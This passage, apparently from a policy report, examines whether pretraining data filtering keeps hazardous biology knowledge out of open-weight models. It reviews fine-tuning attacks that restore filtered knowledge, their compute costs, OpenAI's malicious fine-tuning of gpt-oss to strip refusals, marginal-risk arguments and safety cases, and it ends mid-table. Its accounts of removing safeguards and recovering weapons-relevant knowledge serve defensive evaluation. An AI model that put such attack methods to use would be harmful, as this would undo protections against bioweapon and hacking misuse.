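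*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic used to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues reduced accuracy above chance by nearly half on the robust version of WMDP's biology questions and eliminated it on the option-free version. The tests differ, so these figures don't rank the filters, but they show that a reader learns little from being told only that a developer filtered its data.

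### How far fine-tuning brought the scores back

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, two passes over 24,453 biology papers. They ran it four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice training only a small add-on. None of the ten earlier studies they list had gone beyond 3,000 steps. Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text.

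O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two defences applied after training. One was circuit breaking, and the other combined it with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to bring out unwanted knowledge and then trains the model to suppress it. In their blog post, they report that the circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a minor amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved with fine-tuning, but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one afterwards.

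Further training raised the filtered model's scores but didn't fully close the gap with the unfiltered model. Two descriptions of this result overstate it in opposite directions. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Casper, a co-author, says the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A later study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, described below, says that up to 10,000 steps *recover* the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack. They don't expect filtering to hold against unlimited good data, and hope only that it is enough against attackers who are short of it.

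The attacks had little knowledge to recover, since the strong filter had lowered the score by only 8.5 points on the robust questions and about 12 on the option-free ones. The matching unfiltered model was also weak for its size. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set, to save money for the filtering experiments. A more capable model would have a larger gap to close, but it might also learn faster from the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues also report the average and spread of the four attacks, and the average makes the safeguard look stronger than the attacker's best run would.

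The word list, the classifier's main examples of what to remove and the text for the attack all came from the corpus released with WMDP, which includes the papers behind the exam's biology questions. This gave the attack unusually well-matched material, and the filtered models resisted it for longer than one might expect given that advantage. But the filter, the attack and the exam therefore rely on the same definition of hazardous biology. If a dangerous subject is missing from that corpus, the filter may have let it through, the attack wouldn't have restored it and the score wouldn't have changed in either case.

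O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-breaking models quickly lost their protection, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This may be the study's most useful finding for open weights, because companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents and could remove a circuit-breaking safeguard by accident. In a separate check, training the filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 documents of harmless exam questions raised each model's score on the robust questions by about two points, so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the filtered model's low score.

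Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against some attacks, such as putting solved examples in the prompt, but helped at most slightly against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing deliberately false biology into the last stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the hazardous-knowledge score, perhaps because they taught the model enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

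### Protein models that recovered fully

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) kept fine-tuning filtered protein language models until they caught up with otherwise identical unfiltered models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the study by the UK AI Security Institute and others. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the sequences). The narrowest removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (about 0.1%).

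Before any attack, filtering worked well, and its effect grew with model size. One test scores how closely a model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins from the smallest size to the largest, while models trained without viral proteins improved by only 0.071. The two kinds of model improved equally on other proteins.

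But the average combines very different results for different viruses. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the agreement by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The agreement generally fell most for the families on which the unfiltered model had performed best. A developer who quoted only the average would overstate how much filtering had weakened the model on influenza.

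The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had held back. The table shows how much computing it took to match the unfiltered twin, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), and the cost on rented H100s, a common data-centre chip, at $4 an hour. The figures are ranges because the team scored the models only at intervals.

| Model size | Predicting hidden parts of viral proteins | Cost | Predicting effects of viral mutations | Cost |
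|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs | $16–23 |

The largest amount, $79, is more than some attackers would have to pay. The costs for predicting hidden parts of proteins are based on the group that took longest to recover, proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on proteins from pathogens on biosecurity control lists took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. Performance on influenza proteins had already recovered by the first measurement, after at most $2 of computing.

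The recovery was nearly complete. The restored models still scored up to 0.136 lower than the unfiltered ones on a few sets of laboratory measurements, and they had become slightly worse at non-viral proteins. But when the team trained a restored model and an unfiltered one further on the same mutation measurements, the two scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins.

After the team fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, its agreement on viral mutations also rose, from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a separate set of viral measurements. Predicting the effect of a mutation is partly a general skill, so training on non-viral proteins also improves predictions for viral ones. Fine-tuning a language model on Wikipedia provides no comparable training in virology. A developer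 who tests whether harmless fine-tuning restores hazardous knowledge should therefore include permitted text from neighbouring subjects, such as general microbiology, as well as unrelated text.

Scale, which took part in the study of the genetic model Evo 2, reports that harmful knowledge may also persist in a filtered model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. In that case, an attacker doesn't have to teach the model everything the filter removed.

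The protein results are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues. The largest protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover fully on the harder measure, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million. Predicting a protein sequence is also very different from answering virology questions, so we can't use the protein figures to estimate how many more steps the language models would have needed.

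### Working out the compute bill

Anyone can estimate the computing cost of a fine-tuning attack from a few numbers:

cost = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation) × hourly price.

The factor of 6 is there because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at 34% of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, or about 336 trillion, and costs $4 an hour. They also add a small term for the model's attention mechanism, which the estimates here leave out.

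The attack by O'Brien and colleagues requires 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs. At 336 trillion operations a second, that takes one chip about 10.4 hours and costs about $42.

The measured time roughly agrees with the estimate. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, which have the same peak computing speed as H100s. Maiwald and colleagues assume this covers all four runs, and estimate that one run adjusting all the weights takes about 10 GPU-hours and costs about $50. If the 17 hours covered only one run, that run would have cost about $170 at their price of $5 per GPU-hour. But the chips would then have been working at only about 10% of their peak speed, so the 17 hours more likely covers all four runs.

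Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, but that figure is for an attack that left the filtered models behind their unfiltered twin. Nobody has measured the cost of full recovery. It could still be low, because an attacker who can run a few hundred fine-tuning steps can run many more. O'Brien and colleagues raise this objection to their own result, conceding that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning.

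Many larger models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on the same 305 million tokens takes 54.9 exaFLOPs, or about 45 hours on one chip, and costs about $180. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because the whole model has to fit in memory across several chips, which would probably run less efficiently.

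Failed attempts raise the cost, but not by enough to matter, since twenty runs on the larger model would cost about $3,600. To make an attacker spend $10,000 on a single run, the safeguard would have to withstand training on nearly 17 billion tokens, or about 110 passes over the WMDP biology papers. An attacker would run out of new text to train on long before running out of money for computing.

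The developer's costs are much higher. Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 15,600 chip-hours, or around $62,000 at $4 an hour. Training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data costs the same.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

All of these experiments used small models, so a developer releasing a large one needs to know how the effort needed to recover the knowledge changes with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine standing in for a hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical words and phrases. Removing words and phrases left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents left it equivalent to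 an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

The factor of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from text that contains almost none. It doesn't measure the barrier to an attacker, who supplies medical text directly. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, the model trained with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to catch up as a model unlearned with RMU. The model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. RMU is quick to reverse, so neither model needed much text in absolute terms.

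Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, looked for a stronger method than filtering alone. They removed medical documents from the training text, as others had done, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone caught up with an otherwise identical unfiltered model after fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. A model that also had the extra steps needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

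By the formula above, those 2.09 million tokens cost about four cents, compared with a fifth of a cent for filtering alone. If medical papers are about as long as those in the WMDP corpus, the attacker needs about 335 of them instead of 16. The advantage was only about threefold in the smallest model, so it might be substantial in a very large one, but nobody has shown that yet.

These quantities are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that failed to restore the models of O'Brien and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical prose as well as its twin does. A model can get a long way towards that by learning the field's vocabulary and style, but it has to learn particular facts to answer exam questions. In their longer attacks, the model with suppression caught up with its twin on prose,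 but long afterwards it was still worse at answering medical questions than the model with filtering alone. A developer could therefore report a recovery cost of cents or of many dollars for the same model, depending on the measure.

The studies also seem to disagree about how model size affects the fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less as a proportion of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more, at least for predicting hidden parts of proteins. Part of the difference comes from the experimental setups. Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of original training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning becomes a smaller share as models grow. For example, with filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's models needed between 0.10 and 0.13 million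 tokens at every size, while the original training text grew ninefold.

The absolute number of tokens is more useful than the share for estimating what an attacker would pay. In the protein models, that number rose about threefold between 150 million and 650 million parameters. It may not have risen between 650 million and 3 billion, where the ranges overlap, but the dollar cost still went up because each token takes more computing in a larger model. If the number of tokens stayed the same above 3 billion parameters, full recovery at 30 billion would cost $470 to $790. That is a long extrapolation from one family of protein models, but the number of tokens would have to rise steeply with size before computing became a serious obstacle.

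### What the compute bill leaves out

Data is the most plausible obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, based on what WMDP cost to make, that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. This comparison makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, because much of the expense went on questions written and checked by experts, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of data, which they consider reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are public.

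How much scarce data hinders recovery depends on the knowledge being recovered. The biology behind WMDP is in published papers, so an attacker can collect it with time and some judgement. Truly dangerous details may be unpublished, or scattered in ways that only an expert would recognise, so filtering them out could give much more protection. But WMDP deliberately omits such details, so a recovery test built on it can't show how hard they would be to restore. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for data can hinder attackers.

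Lack of skill is a weaker obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues accept that some attackers can't fine-tune a language model, but anyone who can do a short fine-tuning run can do a longer one.

Recovery may also be incomplete in ways that a single score doesn't show. A model might regain its WMDP score and still be worse than its twin at explaining why an experiment failed. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of papers can also damage other abilities, as it slightly did in the protein models. The developer would see this by running the practical tests of help to an attacker on both the attacked model and the twin.

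Other omissions make the attacker's job look harder than it is. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, fine-tuning all the weights, and warn that cheaper ones may exist. An attacker can also fine-tune the model and then put the papers in the prompt, a combination that beat every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. The cost measured on the day of release is probably the highest it will ever be, because prices fall and methods improve while the published weights stay the same.

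None of these experiments covers hacking, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities in that area. The evidence that filtering has lasting effects comes mainly from biology and medicine, where specialised facts appear in a recognisable set of documents. A developer can't use that evidence to support a low score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

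### One recovered copy serves everyone

Only one person has to pay the cost of recovering the knowledge. Suppose someone spends $20,000 collecting papers and $3,600 on twenty fine-tuning runs, then publishes the resulting model. Everyone else can then download it without needing the data or any knowledge of fine-tuning, two obstacles that the compute cost doesn't include.

People already share modified models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Model-hosting sites can delete a model with recovered knowledge if they notice it, but they struggle to identify uploads that break their rules, and deleting a file doesn't remove copies people have already made.

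It is less certain that anyone would publish a model with restored weapons knowledge. A group planning an attack has good reason to keep its model private, since a public upload would attract attention. But someone might publish one without meaning harm. A filter that removes virology also makes the model less useful for vaccine research, so a university laboratory might fine-tune it on virology papers and share the result with colleagues. Such a laboratory has the papers, skill and computing budget to do this, and can work openly.

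A developer choosing which attacker to test against should therefore consider the best-equipped person or group that might restore the knowledge and publish it, for whatever reason. A filter that would stop a lone amateur with a few dozen papers gives an open release little protection if a well-equipped virology group can undo it and upload the result.

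## Judging open weights by the worst case and by what already exists

Anyone can fine-tune published weights and share the result, so a developer may do better to set the low score aside. It can instead train the model to be as dangerous as possible, test that version, and compare it with models attackers can already download. The case for release depends on how much harm the worst version could do and how much it would add to what is already public.

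### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They point out that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker would modify it.

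They assumed a skilled attacker who can collect specialised training data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The assumed attacker is far stronger than the one in O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment, where a single run cost about $42.

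Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests.

For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser, alternating between reasoning, searching and reading. The training tasks included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, the protocol test BioLP-bench and several of OpenAI's own datasets. They also had another model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. A WMDP score for the attacked model would mean very little because it had trained on the questions, and they used other tests to measure the result.

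For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a terminal with hacking tools and a browser, but blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### What the attack achieved

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table compares the attacked gpt-oss with experts, o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The last two rows use results from the model card, which are for a slightly later version.

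| Test | Expert level | Against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal |
| Know-how that laboratories rarely write down | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA, open-ended) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
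| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |
| Professional hacking challenges | – | – | 3 points below | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | – | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

SecureBio ran four more biology tests, including text-only questions from the VCT. On average, the attacked model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

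The long-form questions show why testing only the released version is misleading. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on them because it refused to answer, but after the attack it beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browser.

The attack made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused those tasks, and the attacked model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as spending too long on slow commands or stopping too early. Other methods of improving performance added no more than four points.

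Wallace and colleagues also estimated what persistence could achieve, using the formula

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The exponent α is below 1 when attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. If p is 10%, for example, twelve independent attempts (α = 1) succeed at least once 72% of the time, but with α = 0.5 the figure is only 31%. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could afford that many, while one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

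The study also included a rough check on data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It hadn't halved those datasets for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Yet with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. Other differences between the models could have hidden an effect of the data changes.

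OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that, even after the attack, gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and leave the final judgement of risk to a broader company process.

### What the outside reviewers could judge

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response to the urgent ones, OpenAI trained on data closer to ProtocolQA, rechecked its ProtocolQA results, stated what it assumed about the attacker, and reported how scores changed with more attempts and with refusals removed. METR considers five of the six implemented and the other only partly addressed. This probably explains why OpenAI counts nine of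 the 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists eight.

That item, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High, matters more than the count suggests. o3 had already beaten the expert level on every one of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a judgement that a model was below High could depend largely on how well it found errors in protocols. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. An outsider can see that the attacked model scored below o3 on most tests, but can't check how far either model was from the thresholds.

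The review was also narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR to judge the reasoning behind its thresholds, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. Such a start-up is much like the well-equipped virology group that a data filter might not stop.

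METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the study.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined to measure how well an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little. That is true of those questions, but a real attacker could well use a closed model for the innocent parts of a project and an open one for the rest.

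### The marginal-risk argument

The comparison with other open models supports a separate argument for release. Define

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't.

If attackers can already download a model that is just as useful to them, the two terms are nearly equal, and withholding the new model protects almost nobody. This holds even if the new model is harmful. OpenAI made this argument for biology after finding that, on most tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the attacked gpt-oss.

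Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them all the same tools. This limitation mostly strengthens their argument, because an attacker could improve DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 too, so the models already available were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of its rivals even before the attack. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

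They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what someone might get from a closed service with a jailbreak. A closed model is a weaker baseline than an open one because its developer can still cut off access.

Equal scores don't guarantee equal danger either, because one model may be easier to run and fine-tune than another, a factor Wallace and colleagues mention. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes. If the existing model with the same score needs a rack of data-centre chips, the new model makes the same help available to many more people.

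### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the best open model scores 40. If each new release scores three points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully say that it added little, but the seventh release will score 61. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

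Defenders can reply that a single developer doesn't control the baseline. If it holds back its model, attackers use the existing one and everyone else loses the benefits of the new one. This is a good reply for a single release, but it is much weaker for a regulator, whose rules apply to many developers at once. It also doesn't account for how each release makes the next one easier to justify. A developer can address this problem by setting an absolute limit in advance and applying the marginal argument only to models that stay below it after a serious attack.

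Another objection is that the comparison models may not have been tested well. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that some developers train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. If so, public benchmarks make existing open models look more capable than they are, and a new model could appear to only match them when it is actually ahead. Unpublished tests reduce this problem. The test on which gpt-oss stood out, TroubleshootingBench, used protocols that weren't online.

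Later methods may also draw out more than the developer managed before release. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that more training on the filtered documents might have helped. A new model's marginal risk may still stay small if, as is usually argued, better methods will improve the older open models too. But absolute risk could rise, because the same new method could push every published model over a threshold at once.

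A worst-case result can therefore go out of date. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* applies the original result to them because the company had added no biology or cybersecurity data. Reusing the result is sensible for a near-copy released soon afterwards, but for a release a year later, the developer would need to repeat the attack with current methods.

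### What open weights are worth

A release with some marginal risk can still be justified if its benefits are large enough. In its comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI says that open weights have helped academics study the internals of models and let people adapt models and run them on their own devices. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also credits open weights with enabling research and broadening access.

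Research on hazardous knowledge benefits from open weights. Ataee and Triantafillou could compare 12 unlearning methods only because Llama, Zephyr and Qwen models were available to download and attack. But three of their four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Much of this research doesn't need the most capable model, so it is a better argument for publishing less capable models than the strongest one.

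Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates that open release of models able to help amateurs significantly with weapons such as pathogens would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is one person's rough judgement, and he doesn't treat it as decisive, because he worries more about future systems that could automate all human intellectual work and perhaps escape control. He thinks open weights reduce that larger danger by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

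People who accept his figure of 100,000 could therefore still disagree about release, because they could disagree about how much safety research depends on having the weights of models at that level. Researchers could instead use weaker open models or get supervised access to closed ones, and neither side has measured how much research would still need the weights.

### How quickly the baseline moves

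The set of comparison models changed while OpenAI was running its study. At first, the main open rival was DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the attacked gpt-oss generally did better. Then other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI concluded were competitive with the attacked gpt-oss. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, though the model had hardly changed.

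*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index of many benchmarks and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged closed models by 177 days.

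| Open model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Ergo | 175 |

The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed. On a different index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the most capable models in existence is probably longer.

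These figures measure general ability, and a model can rank quite differently on hazardous tasks, as Beam's uneven biology results showed. They still give a rough idea of how long a closed model's safeguards matter. A few months after a company releases a model behind strong filters, anyone can download one of similar general ability and run it without filters.

AI models have become much better at hacking since the gpt-oss study. In August 2025, neither o3 nor the attacked gpt-oss could complete a single simulated network attack without hints. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had cheaply turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A developer who now argues that a release adds little to the hacking ability already available is using a far more dangerous baseline than OpenAI did.

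### Open releases in 2026

No published worst-case fine-tune has turned up for Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, although their developers may have run one privately. Amazon's (2026) announcement of Ergo compares it with other models on coding, science and professional work, and promotes the freedom to customise it. Those comparisons don't measure how dangerous someone could make Ergo by training it.

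Amazon has a process for assessing severe risks. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated its closed model Nova 2.0 Lite for risks that included weapons and hacking. In the same evaluation of an open model, testers would also need to fine-tune the model before measuring it.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced open weights for a model with 42 billion active parameters. Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Keeping the stronger model closed is consistent with an absolute limit, but it doesn't show that the weaker one is below that limit.

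Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes asking whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The company, which has published two open models called Inkling, favours releasing in stages and helping defenders prepare. At each stage, a developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports.

A release stage is useful only if it lasts long enough for someone to find problems and act on them. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model as a service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days might be enough for outsiders to run question sets but not a trial with novices, and they couldn't mount a serious attack on the weights before they had them.

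### Where a low score still helps

A low hazardous-knowledge score is still useful for an open release when the model is small or old, has had no training or filtering aimed at the subject, and still scores low after serious fine-tuning. Such a model is probably weak overall, with little ability to make up for the missing facts.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model with 1 billion parameters that scores 28% on WMDP's biology questions. When the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning it on virology papers, its best score is 35%. Attackers can already download Llama-3.2-3B, which scores 62.3%. The new model is unlikely to help anyone who could use Llama instead, and it has little hazardous knowledge even after fine-tuning. The low score therefore supports both the absolute and the marginal argument, and a study on the scale of OpenAI's would be excessive.

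Such a developer has no good reason to skip the fine-tune. Training a model of that size on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used costs about $6 by the compute-cost formula, or $120 for twenty runs with different settings. The developer should keep the test questions out of the training text. Testing the model on a few practical tasks, with access to tools, would show whether it is as weak as its score suggests. This check matters most for hacking.

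Few new models will qualify. A large model doesn't qualify if its developer filtered the subject out of the training data or used unlearning to remove it, however low its score. A retired closed model that its developer now wants to publish may be old but still contain a lot of hazardous biology knowledge. In both cases, the developer has to attack the model and compare the result with the best open models available on the day of release.

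## The weight of the score in a safety case

For most new models, a low hazardous-knowledge score can be only one of several pieces of evidence, and someone has to decide how much to rely on it. A safety case makes that decision easier to check because the developer has to write down its claims, the evidence for each, and what could prove them wrong.

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A closed service and a download are different environments, so a developer that releases the same model both ways needs two safety cases.

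In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues worked out how developers could make such arguments for advanced AI. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the International AI Safety Report and the UK's AI Security Institute have both drawn on their work.

OpenAI has also taken up safety cases. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described the protections it already uses, which include isolating models, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring what models do. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before giving staff access and again before release. If the evidence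 falls short of its standard, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to build a case that a model can't help with cyberattacks. The case starts with a broad claim, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". An argument then either breaks the claim into smaller ones or replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to test. Evidence, such as a test result or an expert's judgement, supports the smallest claims directly. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

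The template divides the claim about cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks, then divides conventional attacks into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers should test at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. Nobody can safely test an attack on a real power grid, so the case uses "capture the flag" challenges instead. The claim holds if the model doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

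Each of these steps needs a further claim to justify it. Splitting the risk into scenarios works only if the list is complete, and substituting practice challenges works only if they are realistic. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters. For example, testers may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer never considers them.

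A low WMDP score would enter a safety case as evidence for its most basic claim, that the model answered few of the test's questions correctly. Hardly anyone will dispute that claim if the developer reports the test properly. Most of the doubt is about the reasoning from there to the claim that the model is safe.

The developer also has to set the threshold before running the test. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' example of a warning sign is a score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developer has to fix the question format in advance too, because the same model can score above 50% on WMDP's full biology part and below 50% on the version without answer options.

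### An inability case written out

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues illustrate four kinds of safety argument with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. He might be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security company might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

A safety case that rests on a low score looks like an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch of one, with the caveat that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't give anyone serious help with a biological attack, and the model scored 27% on WMDP's biology questions. Its case, adapted from the structure that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out, needs all six claims in the table.

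| Claim | Closed service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the ways attackers could use the model | May hold for a time, and logs can reveal uses that nobody foresaw | Harder to defend, because nobody can monitor the copies |
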